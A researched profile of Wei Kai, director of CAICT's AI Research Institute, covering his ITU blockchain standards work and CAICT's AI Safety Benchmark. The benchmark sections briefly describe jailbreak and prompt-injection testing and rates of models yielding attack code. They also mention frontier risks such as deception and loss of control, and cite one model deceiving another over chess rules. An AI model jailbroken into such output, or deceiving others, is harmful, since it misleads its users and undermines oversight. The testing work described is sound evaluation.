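# Wei Kai: career at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology and leadership of its AI Research Institute

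## Wei Kai's posts at CAICT and what is known of his education

Wei Kai (魏凯) directs the Artificial Intelligence Research Institute of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state research body under China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT). Before he moved to AI, he worked at CAICT on big data and blockchain, and he chaired a group on distributed ledgers at the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for telecommunications. Most public information about his career comes from speaker lists, short biographies and brief news items.

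His post matters because CAICT has built a set of safety tests for large AI models, publishes research on the AI industry, and has staff who help draft technical standards. China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes is the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network of institutions rather than a single national laboratory. In such a loose arrangement, a testing body with direct ties to a ministry can have considerable influence. It is harder to establish how much of that influence is Wei's own, since CAICT often publishes under its own name.

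### CAICT and its ministry

CAICT dates its founding to 1957 in its profile at GSA, an association of mobile-equipment suppliers. That makes it much older than the ministry it serves, MIIT, which the Chinese government formed in 2008 to succeed an earlier ministry for the information industry. The new ministry's responsibilities included the internet, wireless communications and electronics production. According to DigiChina's *Knowledge Base* (2018), a profile by a Stanford University project on Chinese technology policy, CAICT was formerly called the Chinese Academy of Telecommunications Research, and some people in the industry still used that name in 2018.

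In its 2020 catalogue *新基建产品手册*, issued under its short Chinese name, 中国信通院, CAICT calls itself a research "public institution" (事业单位) directly under MIIT. The Chinese state sets up public institutions to provide services such as research, teaching or health care. They are neither ministries nor companies, and they have administrative powers only where the state delegates them. CAICT describes its role in national strategy, policy, standards, testing and certification as "support" (支撑).

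The 5G trials of the late 2010s are one example of how CAICT supports MIIT. According to DigiChina, MIIT oversaw the trials, which checked whether equipment met performance and other technical standards. CAICT did much of the testing as a key technical certifier in the IMT-2020 Promotion Group, the 5G body that MIIT had set up with China's planning commission and science ministry.

CAICT was also among the outside technical organisations certified to take part in cybersecurity reviews of network products. Its experts had contributed to the Cybersecurity Law, on which those reviews rest, and sat on working groups of the national committee for information-security standards. CAICT could therefore help draft a law, work on the standards under it and then examine products, and this combination probably explains more of its influence than any formal power does.

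CAICT also runs testing as a business under the brand China Telecommunication Technology Labs, which it describes in *China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT)*, a member profile at the Car Connectivity Consortium, an industry group for linking phones and cars. The 2020 catalogue is also partly a sales document, in which CAICT offered local governments and companies research and support services in fields from 5G and blockchain to AI. CAICT compiled it after China's leadership had called for faster building of 5G networks and data centres.

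The policy research appears mostly as white papers and annual reports. A recent one is CAICT's *人工智能产业发展研究报告(2025 年)* (2026), a survey of the AI industry. In the preface, CAICT argues that AI moved from being capable towards useful during 2025, and that competition over AI standards has intensified worldwide.

DigiChina saw the 2018 white papers as partly an effort by MIIT to claim a role in key technologies when other centres of power in the Chinese state were also setting standards and strategy. It added that CAICT's senior leaders presented the ministry's view in their articles and editorials. These remarks are eight years old and neither concerned Wei, but they are still a reason to treat his speeches with some care, because listeners may be unable to tell whether a CAICT director is giving his own opinion or the ministry's.

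Top officials move between CAICT and MIIT. On 20 September 2026 the State Council, China's cabinet, announced that it had made Yu Xiaohui a vice minister of MIIT (state news agency 新华网, *国务院任免国家工作人员*, 2026). Yu had been president of CAICT and deputy secretary of its Communist Party committee, according to a notice on the website of China's national radio (央广网, *余晓晖任工业和信息化部副部长*, 2026). His appointment should make it easier for CAICT's staff to get their work read at the ministry, though it gives them none of the ministry's authority.

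CAICT also houses the secretariat of the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA), an alliance of Chinese companies and institutes. In 2018, DigiChina described CAICT as the MIIT body that took part in overseeing important industry alliances, and gave the industrial internet alliance as an example. Some CAICT staff also have roles in the AIIA. Hu Naying works in the AI Research Institute's Department of Safety and Governance and heads the governance group of the alliance's committee on security and safety, according to her AI Standards Hub profile, *Naying Hu*. Wei also holds a position in the AIIA.

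### From big data and blockchain to AI

The earliest dated account of Wei's career is a speaker biography from May 2021, in ITU's *Biographies*. He was then vice director of CAICT's Cloud and Big Data Institute, where he led a research group on big data and blockchain. The group worked on the technology itself and on consulting, standardisation, testing and certification, which is nearly the whole range of CAICT's activities. The biography also covers his positions at ITU and the Trusted Blockchain Initiatives, a company network he founded.

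ITU also credited him with membership in the core drafting group for several national industrial policies and standards, but did not name them. Speakers commonly supply their own biographies, so the claim is best read as Wei's or CAICT's description of his work. It is plausible for someone in his position, but without the documents' titles, nobody can check which ones he worked on or what he contributed.

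Wei Li, another deputy director at the same institute, works on cloud computing and related services. According to *Wei Li*, a speaker page from the mobile-industry congress MWC Shanghai, he leads a working group on cloud standards in the China Communications Standards Association, chairs one of the association's committees, and has written more than 50 international and industry standards. The site prints surnames last, so his surname is Li, and Wei Kai appears there as "Kai Wei". Judging by Wei Li's career, the deputies seem to have divided the institute by technology, with Wei Li taking cloud computing and Wei Kai taking big data and blockchain, and much of the job seems to have been work on outside committees.

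By July 2024 Wei had changed fields. On 5 July he spoke in Shanghai at a forum on the safety of advanced AI. The host, the Beijing AI safety consultancy Concordia AI (2024), introduced him in its account of the day as director of the AI Research Institute. This is the earliest dated evidence of his present title. No public source gives the date of his appointment, but he must have taken up the post by the day of the forum. He probably did so after the ITU biography of May 2021, though conference biographies can be out of date when they appear.

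His title has not changed since, although translations of it vary. For a June 2025 summit on connected manufacturing, MWC Shanghai's *Kai Wei* listed him as "GM", presumably general manager, of CAICT's AI institute. That is probably a loose translation of 所长, the usual Chinese word for the head of a research institute, and not a separate job. A month later China Daily (2025) described him as the institute's director and as co-lead of the standards programme in the AI committee of the World Internet Conference, a China-based international organisation. The British computer scientist Wendy Hall chaired the committee, which had a separate programme for AI safety and governance under other leaders.

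The most recent evidence of Wei's title is a short news item, *信通院人工智能所所长一行到亚信安全参观交流* (2026), which the financial news outlet Yicai (第一财经) published on 13 September 2026. It reports a visit by Wei and colleagues to AsiaInfo Security, a Chinese cybersecurity firm, and calls him 所长 (director) in both the headline and the text. The two sides discussed trends in the AI industry, the firm's AI capabilities and security governance, and reached what the item called a broad consensus on working together in several areas. Yicai took all this from the company. That hardly matters for Wei's title, since a host has good reason to get a guest's rank right. The reported consensus deserves less trust because the item mentions no contract, project or sum of money.

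No dated record of Wei Kai predates May 2021. A vice director of a CAICT institute would normally have spent years in more junior posts, at the academy or elsewhere, but any earlier posts Wei held are not on the public record.

### Education

No reliable source gives Wei's degrees, his university or the year he joined CAICT. The only hint about his education is that AI for Good, ITU's programme on beneficial uses of AI, lists "Dr. Wei Kai" among the speakers at a roundtable on standards for computing in space. Two of the other speakers are listed without a title, so the organisers did not give one to everybody. However, ITU's 2021 biography called him "Mr. Wei Kai", on a page that credited each of the other four people with a doctorate. He may have finished a doctorate in the years between, but it is equally possible that one of the two pages is wrong, so the titles are not enough to establish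 that he has one.

A search for Wei Kai's name in Chinese turns up a different man whose name is written with the same two characters. Quark's *魏凯*, an encyclopedia entry from a Chinese search engine, describes a researcher who works on telescopes and laser guide stars at the Institute of Optics and Electronics of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. He took a first degree at Huazhong University of Science and Technology in 2003 and a doctorate in optical engineering at the University of the Chinese Academy of Sciences in 2010. He has held posts at the optics institute ever since, including the years when CAICT's Wei Kai was working on blockchain. Any profile that gives the CAICT director a doctorate in optics confuses the two men.

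### The institute and its director's authority

The founding date of the AI Research Institute and the details of Wei's appointment to it are unclear. CAICT creates such units itself. Its *Institute of Industrial Internet & Internet of Things* describes one that it set up at the end of 2018 to cover internet domain names, identifiers for connected devices and blockchain. The AI institute presumably began in the same way. It is not known whether Wei was its first director or succeeded someone else.

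CAICT was working on AI before Wei moved into the field. It had published a white paper on AI safety and ethics by October 2018 and was offering AI services in the catalogue of April 2020. A year later, Wei's biography was still entirely about data and blockchain. When he came to AI, he brought experience of building tests and standards for a different technology.

Little of the institute's structure is public. Hu Naying's profile shows that it has a Department of Safety and Governance. It also has at least one deputy director, Wu Tongning (巫彤宁), whom three journalists from a Shandong newspaper interviewed at an AI industry conference in October 2026. The headline of their video, *视频｜中国信通院人工智能研究所巫彤宁：AI要落地，标准要先行* (王, 李 and 王, 2026), summarizes Wu's message that standards have to come first if AI is to reach practical use. Wu was also there to explain an official campaign to cultivate companies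 that supply AI applications. Explaining policy to industry is evidently part of the institute leaders' work.

A director's authority has to be inferred from cases like these. Wei's earlier career suggests that CAICT managers have real freedom to start projects. As a vice director, he led the team that proposed a framework for assessing blockchain platforms, and he brought companies together around it. As director, he presents the institute's work, including the AI Safety Benchmark, in China and abroad, and meets companies to discuss cooperation. Concordia AI reported that at the 2024 Shanghai forum he argued that third-party testers act as a bridge and provide a public good that can lower the cost of safety for industry. This argument supports testing as a service. A tester in that role can tell a company that its model has failed, but the test alone does not give the tester power to keep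 the model off the market.

No account of Wei's work describes him issuing a binding rule, licensing a product or penalising a company, and nothing suggests that a director can do so on his own authority. In the 5G trials, the ministry kept oversight even where CAICT did the certifying. Whoever writes the first draft of a standard or policy shapes what others later approve, and if ITU's biography is right, Wei has done that several times. But ministries and standards bodies decide whether to approve the draft, and they may change it.

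CAICT has not disclosed who sets the institute's budget, who chooses the models it tests, or whether Wei must approve a result before the academy releases it. As director, Wei would ordinarily have a say in all three, but this is an inference from his title.

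## Blockchain standards at the International Telecommunication Union

Before he moved to AI, Wei's main international work was on distributed ledger technology (DLT) at ITU-T, the standards-making arm of ITU. In DLT systems, such as blockchain, many computers keep and update a shared record. No public source names a big data standard that he worked on, but his blockchain work is much easier to follow because ITU keeps dated records of who drafted what.

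### How a focus group's papers become standards

ITU-T calls its standards Recommendations. Companies and governments adopt them voluntarily unless a national law makes them compulsory. Permanent committees called study groups write the Recommendations. Each study group divides its work into numbered topics called Questions, each led by an expert called a Rapporteur.

A focus group is a temporary body outside this structure. According to ITU's summary of the rules, it chooses its own members, working methods, financing and types of output, so it can work quickly. Its papers are not Recommendations, but the parent study group can upgrade them through its normal approval procedure. In the presentation *ITU Standards for Blockchain and Distributed Ledger Technology*, ITU official Adolph (2019) called focus groups "pre-standardization" and noted that they admit non-members, while only ITU members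 can take part in the study groups.

ITU-T's advisory group, TSAG, set up the Focus Group on Application of Distributed Ledger Technology in May 2017. According to ITU's *TSB Circular 33* (2017), TSAG appointed David Watrin of the Swiss telecoms company Swisscom as chairman and opened the group to any willing individual from an ITU member country. The group had to approve its papers by consensus. TSAG gave it 18 months from its first meeting, with the option of an extension, and it took almost 22 months.

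### From vice-chairman to head of the group

Wei became a vice-chairman at the first meeting, in Geneva in October 2017. Watrin nominated him and Maxim Grigoriev of Russia's central bank, and the participants agreed by applause, according to *第１回FG DLT会合報告* by 高木 (2018), a Japanese communications ministry official. Two people wanted to lead the working group on the technical reference framework, and the meeting could not settle the matter, so Wei took charge of the group temporarily.

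He was still vice-chairman in October 2018. By April 2019 he chaired the focus group, according to ITU's *Blockchain expert group discusses use cases in Madrid* (2019). Adolph's presentation from the same month listed him and Suzana Maranhão Moreno of the Brazilian Development Bank as its leaders. Watrin's reasons for leaving are not public.

Sources differ slightly on Wei's title. He called himself "Chairman" in his slides of August 2019, but ITU's *Final report of FG DLT to TSAG* (2019), which went to the advisory group that September, lists him as "Acting Chairman". TSAG itself had appointed Watrin, so "Acting" may mean that it never formally confirmed Wei as his successor. In practice, Wei led the group through at least its last two meetings.

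The group met seven times between October 2017 and August 2019. Attendance ranged from 47 participants at the fourth meeting, in Beijing, to 81 at the first. Over the seven meetings, more than a third of the participants joined remotely.

Wei's slides give the number of DLT use cases that the group collected as 50. In the final report, ITU said that the group had given priority to 39 that had reached at least a proof of concept, while an ITU news item spoke of "some 60". The differences probably come from counting at different stages. The group turned this material into eight papers:

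- a set of terms and definitions
- an overview of DLT
- a survey of existing standards work
- a report on use cases
- a reference architecture, which describes the common parts of a DLT system and which the group checked against 14 live platforms
- assessment criteria for DLT platforms
- a report on regulation
- an outlook on future technology

Wei's *ITU-T FG DLT outcomes and the way forward* lists nine barriers to adoption, which he took from the group's use-case report. The technical barriers were the difficulty of fitting DLT to older infrastructure, data security, remaining points of failure, and the "trilemma", in which a system usually has to give up some decentralisation, scalability or security to gain more of the others. The rest were privacy risks, high costs, slow returns on investment, uncertain regulation and a lack of standards.

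Wei's view of blockchain was fairly sober. "With the exception of cryptocurrency, we don't yet see any killer apps," he told ITU when the group's papers came out. He called the idea of a world without central banks or governments "simply too radical" and expected a compromise between blockchain and existing law.

Wei proposed that the study groups adopt the papers, that the groups working on DLT hold joint meetings, and that they continue to discuss how DLT could serve the UN's development goals. The final report recommended sending five of the eight papers to Question 22 in Study Group 16 and the other three to Question 14 in Study Group 17, which deals with security. Wei was already the Rapporteur of Question 22, so the group he headed was recommending that most of its work go to another group he led. It did so because many of its participants came from start-ups and small companies outside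 ITU, and Study Group 16 was taking part in a trial that let such companies join free of charge.

### The assessment criteria, from CAICT's framework to a Recommendation

D3.3, the group's assessment criteria, is the paper most closely linked to Wei. At the first meeting, CAICT presented the Trusted Blockchain framework that Wei's team had proposed, along with indicators and test methods for DLT. According to 高木, the participants asked for more detail, and CAICT was to supply an English translation. D3.3 was almost certainly based on this framework, though it is unclear how much of CAICT's text remained.

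Study Group 16 registered a future Recommendation on the subject on 5 July 2018, more than a year before the focus group finished its paper. The draft had 17 criteria in April 2019, by Adolph's count, and 25 when the focus group adopted it on 1 August. Its principal authors were Baixue Yang and Wei Kai of CAICT and Ruifeng Hu of Huawei, according to ITU's *Assessment criteria for distributed ledger technology platforms* (2019). Three people from outside the two organisations reviewed it. The August text had a section on economic incentives, which were absent from Adolph's April diagram of the criteria. Lisa Tan, a reviewer who gave her affiliation as Economic Design, may have prompted the addition.

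D3.3 covers five areas:

| Area | Examples of what a tester examines | Where the test takes place |
|---|---|---|
| Core functions | Creating accounts, processing transactions, reaching agreement when some computers fail or act maliciously | Test environment |
| Application functions | User authentication, stability, privacy | Production environment |
| Operation functions | Monitoring the network, recovering from failure, archiving data | Production environment |
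| Performance | Speed and delay | Controlled laboratory |
| Ecosystem | Maturity, running costs, dependence on one supplier | Review of disclosed information |

The vendor must disclose the details, and the tester checks them by reading documents or running the system. The main performance measure is transactions per second, the number of transactions processed divided by the time taken. The tester must also state the hardware, the network layout and the type of deployment, because a speed figure means little without them.

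D3.3 sets no minimum speed. Some of its other requirements are vague, such as "enough" computers taking part in reaching agreement, or encryption of "acceptable efficiency". It is a good checklist for comparing products, but two testers could reach different verdicts on the same platform.

Study Group 16 agreed on 3 July 2020 to put the paper forward for approval, according to ITU's approval record. By then it had 27 criteria. It became Recommendation F.751.1 on 13 August. ITU's work programme entry, *Assessment criteria for distributed ledger technology (DLT) platforms* (2020), lists Kai Wei and Yihui Zhang as the editors. The footer of ITU's summary of the draft still carried the number D3.3, which suggests that they were working directly from the focus group's file.

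A later Recommendation, F.751.7 of December 2022, dealt with some of the vagueness by providing a test case for each criterion in F.751.1, with a purpose, a procedure and an expected result (ITU, 2022).

### The Trusted Blockchain Initiatives

During the ITU work, CAICT was already testing products in China. It launched the Trusted Blockchain Initiatives (TBI) in April 2018 with 158 companies, and the network had 225 by October, according to 央广网. ITU's 2021 biography of Wei put the figure at 300 and described him as TBI's founder and secretary general. In the preface to its *区块链白皮书（2019年）* (2019), a white paper published jointly with TBI, CAICT said that it had launched the network itself. Wei probably set up TBI as part of his job, which would make the two accounts compatible.

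TBI planned to develop standards at three levels, starting with group standards agreed among its members, then standards for the whole Chinese industry and international standards. By October 2018 it had made some progress on the group standards, and the ITU work contributed to the international standards.

TBI released its first test results on 9 October 2018 at a summit in Beijing, which it hosted with CAICT and the China Communications Standards Association. The ITU focus group held its fourth meeting in the city the same week. According to the programme, CAICT's *Trusted Blockchain Summit 2018* (2018), the association's secretary general was to present the results and a vice-director of CAICT the prizes for the ten best applications, followed by speakers from Baidu, Tencent and Ant Financial. Wei sat on a panel about international standards as vice-chairman of the focus group.

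央广网 reported that Tencent's blockchain came first in the tests but did not give any scores. A smaller firm, Wealedger, passed the functional test and received a certificate from CAICT. For a vendor, a certificate from an institute under MIIT was evidently worth advertising. Analogix's company notice, *Wealedger Technology Has Passed National Trusted Blockchain Test* (2018), called the test "national", although a research institute, a standards association and a company network organised the summit.

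CAICT therefore helped write the criteria, brought together the companies that sold blockchain products, and certified those products. It could take on all three roles because it already worked on telecommunications standards and testing, and because blockchain had few technical standards in 2018. MIIT's chief economist, Wang Xinzhe, told the summit that the ministry would speed up work on the most important standards and take a larger part in blockchain work at ITU and other international bodies.

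The arrangement has practical advantages, because testers learn which requirements are too vague to check and companies know how their systems work. Guo Rui, a vice president in Tencent's financial technology business, argued at the summit that the industry needed common definitions and pass marks because otherwise each vendor would use terms in its own way. Guo had an interest in this, as Tencent had just come top, but the argument is reasonable. Wei similarly defended the focus group's process, telling ITU in Madrid that a "very diverse, dedicated group of experts" had judged contributions on their merits.

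There are also conflicts of interest. Companies can press for criteria that suit their own products, and a tester that wants its network to grow has a reason not to fail too many members. One of D3.3's three principal authors worked for Huawei, which was selling a blockchain cloud service by 2019. ITU's outside reviewers and approval procedure provided some check on the wording of the criteria, but they gave ITU no control over how CAICT ran its tests in China. The first test results came out almost two years before F.751.1 existed.

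There is no known published criticism of CAICT's combination of roles in blockchain, and none of the defences above directly addresses the conflict of interest. The closest outside comment, in the American think tank New America's *Profile* (2018), was about the academy as a whole. It said that CAICT was "more than a brain trust" and had significant regulatory roles. None of this is evidence that the results were biased, but a buyer would have had good reason to ask for the scores and test conditions behind a certificate.

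### Question 22 and its successor

Wei's longest-running ITU post is Rapporteur. He was already leading Question 22 in August 2019, while finishing the focus group's work. ITU's *Multimedia aspects of distributed ledger technologies and e-services* lists the Question's tasks, which include writing Recommendations on terms, system architecture, testing and evaluation for DLT. A Rapporteur organises the drafting and has considerable influence over a text, but the members decide whether to approve it.

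He held this post while also serving at TBI. When he presented the assessment criteria at a webinar in December 2020, ITU (2020) listed him as both Rapporteur and TBI's secretary general, so listeners would have known that he also ran an industry network with an interest in the subject.

Study Group 16 approved a guideline on the use of DLT in finance at its meeting in June and July 2020. SESEC (2020), a European project that follows standards policy in China, reported that the Digital Currency Research Institute of China's central bank led the project and that CAICT and Huawei were among the co-initiators. It called the guideline the first international standard project on financial blockchain that China had led. SESEC did not mention Wei, and CAICT's involvement does not show that he worked on the guideline.

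Question 22 has since moved to Study Group 21 as Question 12. ITU's *Multimedia aspects of distributed ledger technologies and related services* lists Wei as its Rapporteur for the 2025–2028 study period and Liangliang Zhang, Huawei's director of DLT standardisation, as his associate. Wei has thus kept his blockchain post at ITU since becoming head of CAICT's AI institute. The group now maintains eight Recommendations, including F.751.1 and F.751.7, up from three in an earlier version of its mandate. It now also studies how DLT relates to other technologies, including AI.

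## Model testing and research reports at the AI Research Institute

CAICT writes its own criteria for testing AI models and certifies the products, much as it did for blockchain platforms. It began testing other organisations' AI systems in 2018. By March 2024 it had evaluated more than 60 large models from over 30 organisations, including Huawei, Baidu and the start-ups Zhipu and MiniMax, according to *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, a review of Chinese institutions that do work similar to that of the American and British AI safety institutes.

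Much of this testing assesses how useful a product is. CAICT's evaluation platform, Fangsheng, is named after the earliest standardised measure in Chinese history. It covers capabilities, readiness for use and safety. The safety part began as a separate project, the AI Safety Benchmark, which CAICT launched in April 2024 with the AIIA's safety governance committee.

In a mid-2024 research report on Fangsheng, CAICT listed helping regulators as one of the platform's four purposes. It called the hidden risks of AI a "sword of Damocles" and cited AI pioneer and Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton's fear that AI could take over from humanity. Most of the benchmark's questions were about more ordinary problems.

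### How the AI Safety Benchmark works

Each round starts with a call for companies to enter their models. The testers have a bank of 400,000 Chinese-language questions, which use text, images and video. They put a selection to each model and judge whether it answers acceptably, refuses or fails. In August 2024 the questions fell into three categories:

| Category | What the questions cover |
|---|---|
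| Social ethics | Bias and discrimination, mental and physical health, insults and hatred, public order and morality, "AI consciousness" |
| Data security | Personal privacy, corporate secrets |
| "Bottom lines and red lines" | Politically sensitive content, illegal content |

The heading "AI consciousness" covers "anti-human inclinations" and a phrase that *Chinese AISI Counterparts* translates as "appeals for rights". Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist who translates Chinese writing on AI, rendered it as "appeal for power" in *Abandoned?*, a 2025 issue of his newsletter ChinAI. The Chinese words for "rights" and "power" sound the same, and CAICT's chart had two other apparent typing errors. "Rights" is still the more likely reading, because Chinese legal scholars use the same phrase for AI systems that ask humans to grant them rights. In either case, the testers are judging what a model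 writes, which is weak evidence that it wants anything, because a model that pleads for its freedom may only be imitating science fiction.

CAICT calculates two scores. If *N* is the number of questions, *A* the number of accurate and appropriate answers and *R* the number of refusals, then:

- Responsibility Score = *A* / *N*
- Safety Score = (*A* + *R*) / *N*

The gap between the Safety Score and the Responsibility Score is *R* / *N*, the share of questions that the model refused. A model that refused everything would have a perfect Safety Score and a Responsibility Score of zero, so a developer cannot do well on both by making its model overcautious. However, the formulas give every question the same weight, so a rude reply lowers the scores as much as working instructions for making a poison.

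The scores also depend on what the testers consider appropriate. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* notes that institutions linked to the Chinese party-state may differ from safety institutes in democracies on public order and morality. The difference is sharper on politically sensitive questions, because a model can lose marks for an answer that a foreign tester would consider true.

Companies have a commercial reason to take part. Several experts consulted for the review said that developers use their scores to show customers the quality of their products.

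### The rounds of 2024

In the first round, CAICT tested eight models with 7,343 questions. Seven were Chinese: Qwen1.5, 360gpt-pro, ChatGLM3, Baichuan, SenseChat, AquilaChat2 and InternLM. The eighth was Llama 2, from the American company Meta. The models had between 6 billion and 72 billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training.

The benchmark's questions came from 12 areas, including gender, ethnic and religious bias, dangerous chemicals, violent content, intellectual property and anti-human tendencies. Politically sensitive content was not one of the 12, although it later appeared in the benchmark's list of categories. CAICT named the eight models and published their scores, but did not say which score belonged to which model.

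CAICT released the second-quarter results on 30 July 2024. In August it added attack methods to the benchmark, including prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads, and jailbreaking, in which a user words a request to get around the model's safeguards. These additions mattered because a model that refuses a plain harmful request may still comply when the user disguises it.

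For the fourth quarter, CAICT tested seven language models and nine multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, against various attacks. It again did not attribute scores to companies.

Ding compared the benchmark with two other Chinese safety tests, SuperCLUE-Safety and Flames, and called CAICT's "the clear standout in terms of regular updates". The developers of the other two had published little since their first releases. All the models tested in CAICT's first round are now obsolete, so regular testing is much more useful than one large set of old scores.

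### Hallucinations, malicious code and agents

The range of published results narrowed in 2025. The first-quarter update, which CAICT released on 8 May, covered only hallucinations, the false statements that models present as fact. A later CAICT report included hallucination rates for 15 models, which varied widely but were all above 10%.

Ding at first took the update as a sign that the benchmark was shrinking. He corrected himself in ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026) because he had missed detailed tests of models that write code. Even with those tests, the results CAICT published in 2025 covered much less than the original benchmark.

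The coding tests are the most informative that CAICT has published. They covered 15 open-source models, including nine from Alibaba, four from Zhipu and two from DeepSeek. The testers looked for faults, such as invented or broken code, and checked whether the models would help with cyberattacks. CAICT rated one model's risk as controllable, three as low, nine as medium and two as high. It first released results in July 2025 and published them in full that November.

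Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports that in tests using ordinary-language requests for code, people without expertise obtained working attack code in 32.7% of attempts. About 9.5% of the outputs could do real harm without any changes. The models rejected fewer than 40% of advanced prompt attacks and resisted requests to rewrite existing code for malicious purposes only 53.7% of the time.

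These rates show that the safeguards were weak. They are less useful for judging how much the models add to the danger, since an amateur can also find attack code with a search engine. At the Shanghai forum where Wei spoke in July 2024, Chris Meserole, head of the industry body Frontier Model Forum, had recommended that testers measure this added danger.

CAICT also worked with Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company, to test DeepSeek's R1, a reasoning model that writes out intermediate steps before it answers. About 6% of its reasoning processes touched on sensitive categories, which CAICT called a "new type of content security risk". The finding is a reason to check the reasoning as well as the final answer, but it does not mean that 6% of the answers were harmful.

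CAICT also reported that the rate of harmful output from one Chinese reasoning model rose by 200% when testers tried to induce such output. This figure is hard to interpret without the starting rate, because a rise from 1% to 3% and a rise from 20% to 60% are both increases of 200%.

On 10 February 2026 CAICT released AI Safety Benchmark 2.0, its largest revision so far. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* lists three additions to the existing tests of content, resistance to attack and applications:

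- frontier safety, which includes self-awareness, deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields
- safety in particular settings, such as energy, finance and transport
- the safety of agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks, and of the platforms that run them

CAICT began evaluating agents in April 2024, at first mainly checking how well they planned, used tools and served their users. Its first results of 2026 covered the safety of agents that run on a user's own device. These agents rarely produced harmful text, but many could not reliably refuse unsafe or malicious tasks. A test that used only questions and answers would have missed this weakness, which becomes more serious as people let agents send messages or change files.

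In March 2026 CAICT invited companies to enter another set of assessments, including ones for coding models, AI smartphones and platforms for developing large models. It planned to run the tests in June and July, then issue certificates and publish the results. Concordia AI pointed out that the categories for the first half of the year covered only part of Benchmark 2.0, and that CAICT had not made clear when it would test the full range of frontier risks. The new framework is therefore better evidence of CAICT's concerns than of how Chinese models behave.

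CAICT sometimes helps fix the problems it studies. When the agent software OpenClaw spread quickly in China in early 2026, researchers from CAICT, Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Nanjing University disclosed a vulnerability in it and published a patch.

MIIT has evidently not given CAICT a monopoly on safety benchmarks. Later in 2026 another MIIT institute, the National Industrial Information Security Development Research Centre, began recruiting companies and experts for a benchmark that would cover 31 risks, according to the South China Morning Post's *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*. The centre argued that current frameworks did not meet the complex needs of safety governance. It is unclear how its benchmark will relate to CAICT's.

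### Research reports on AI safety and industry

In November 2023, before the earliest evidence of Wei as institute director, CAICT published a "blue paper" on governing large models. The paper discussed sexist stereotypes, help with cyberattacks, widening inequality and the loss of human control over AI, which it linked to the difficulty of predicting what a model will be able to do after training. It also proposed that countries develop testing methods together while respecting one another's "political security", which would let each government keep its own rules on political content.

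CAICT set out its priorities more clearly in a 58-page AI safety report on 24 November 2025. It identified two model-level "frontier risks": resistance to alignment (efforts to make a model follow human intentions) and the development of self-awareness. As an example of self-awareness, it cited AI agents conversing in a non-human language. This is weak evidence, because programs can exchange compressed signals without being aware of anything.

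The report's main proposal is a method for deciding which risks to tackle first. It uses the severity of the harm, its likelihood and the maturity of the technology:

- **High priority:** severe and likely risks that current systems already pose.
- **Medium priority:** problems such as data leaks from chatbots in certain industries, which are likely but less severe.
- **Medium-low priority:** self-awareness and loss of control in artificial general intelligence, which would be very severe but which CAICT considers unlikely in the near term.
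- **Low priority:** risks of limited reach, or from applications that are still at the proof-of-concept stage.

This is a sensible way to divide a limited budget among familiar problems. It works less well for a rare catastrophe, because its likelihood is hard to estimate and there may be little time to prepare once the technology is mature. CAICT partly allowed for this by recommending long-term monitoring and technical preparation for loss of control. It included the subject in Benchmark 2.0 less than three months later, which fits that recommendation.

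The report did not discuss chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks. Concordia AI found this surprising because Yu Xiaohui, then CAICT's president, had spoken publicly about the importance of these risks. The new benchmark's category for misuse in dangerous fields may cover them.

ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)* describes another CAICT publication, which has a similar title to the November report and may be a different version of it. Its four authors came from CAICT, the AIIA, MIIT and the Ministry of Public Security. ChinAI gives their affiliations but not their names, so we have no basis for crediting Wei. The mix of authors shows how closely the government departments that use CAICT's research can be involved in it.

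The authors cited foreign research, including a German study of jailbreaks, Stanford University's AI Index and a list of language-model vulnerabilities from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, an international software-security group. They also listed failures of "value alignment" among the unknown risks of rapidly improving models.

Some of their examples are stronger than others. They cited the Chinese news platform Jinri Toutiao, which had blocked more than 930,000 pieces of low-quality AI-generated content, according to its report for 2024. This is direct evidence of a large moderation problem, although the figure comes from the platform itself. They also mentioned a game in which DeepSeek persuaded ChatGPT that the rules of chess had changed, but a single game is weak evidence of how often models deceive each other.

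The authors cited KawaiiGPT, a tool for hackers that users could install in under five minutes, to show that open-source software makes misuse easier. Ding contrasted this with an outside analysis that found such tools helpful to low-level hackers but technically underwhelming. Easy installation lets more people try an attack but doesn't make the attacks more sophisticated.

In its January 2026 survey of the AI industry, CAICT gave much more attention to progress and practical use. It described agents as an important form of AI application, and reported that developers had begun to put the quality of training data ahead of quantity and that competition over computing centres had reached the gigawatt scale. It also expected AI to develop from a tool into a "partner". The foreword does not name Wei, so these are best read as CAICT's views.

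### Wei's argument for third-party testing

Wei's views on testing are clearest in his remarks at the forum in Shanghai on 5 July 2024. According to Concordia AI's summary, he spoke about gaps in the understanding of model performance as AI capabilities changed quickly. He also introduced the AI Safety Benchmark and its priorities for the second quarter, stressing societal ethics and its role in checking "red lines" or "bottom lines" in the development and use of AI. Concordia AI hosted the forum and had worked with CAICT that spring to collect examples of good safety practice.

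The phrase "red lines" could easily have misled foreign listeners. In international debates about AI safety, it often means limits on dangerous abilities or uses, such as a system copying itself without permission. In CAICT's benchmark that year, the "red lines" category covered politically sensitive and illegal content. A model could pass CAICT's questions and still have dangerous abilities that nobody had tested.

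At the roundtable that followed, Wei argued that third-party testing is a public good that lowers industry's costs. The cost argument is fairly strong, because if CAICT builds one large set of questions, dozens of companies don't have to write their own. Small developers probably save the most. Companies can benefit even if CAICT never publishes their scores.

The claim about a public good is more doubtful. Economists use the term for something everyone can use without leaving less for others. A published safety score would fit that description, but an anonymous one does not help a buyer choose between two products. Ruimin He, Singapore's chief AI officer, described a different approach at the same roundtable. Singapore had shared AI Verify, an open-source testing toolkit, so companies could use it themselves.

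CAICT has reason to keep its questions secret, because if it published them all, developers could train their models on the answers and high scores would then mean little. It also has reason to give companies time to fix faults, because they enter voluntarily and some might stay away if a bad result would appear under their name. Neither reason justifies withholding the names for good.

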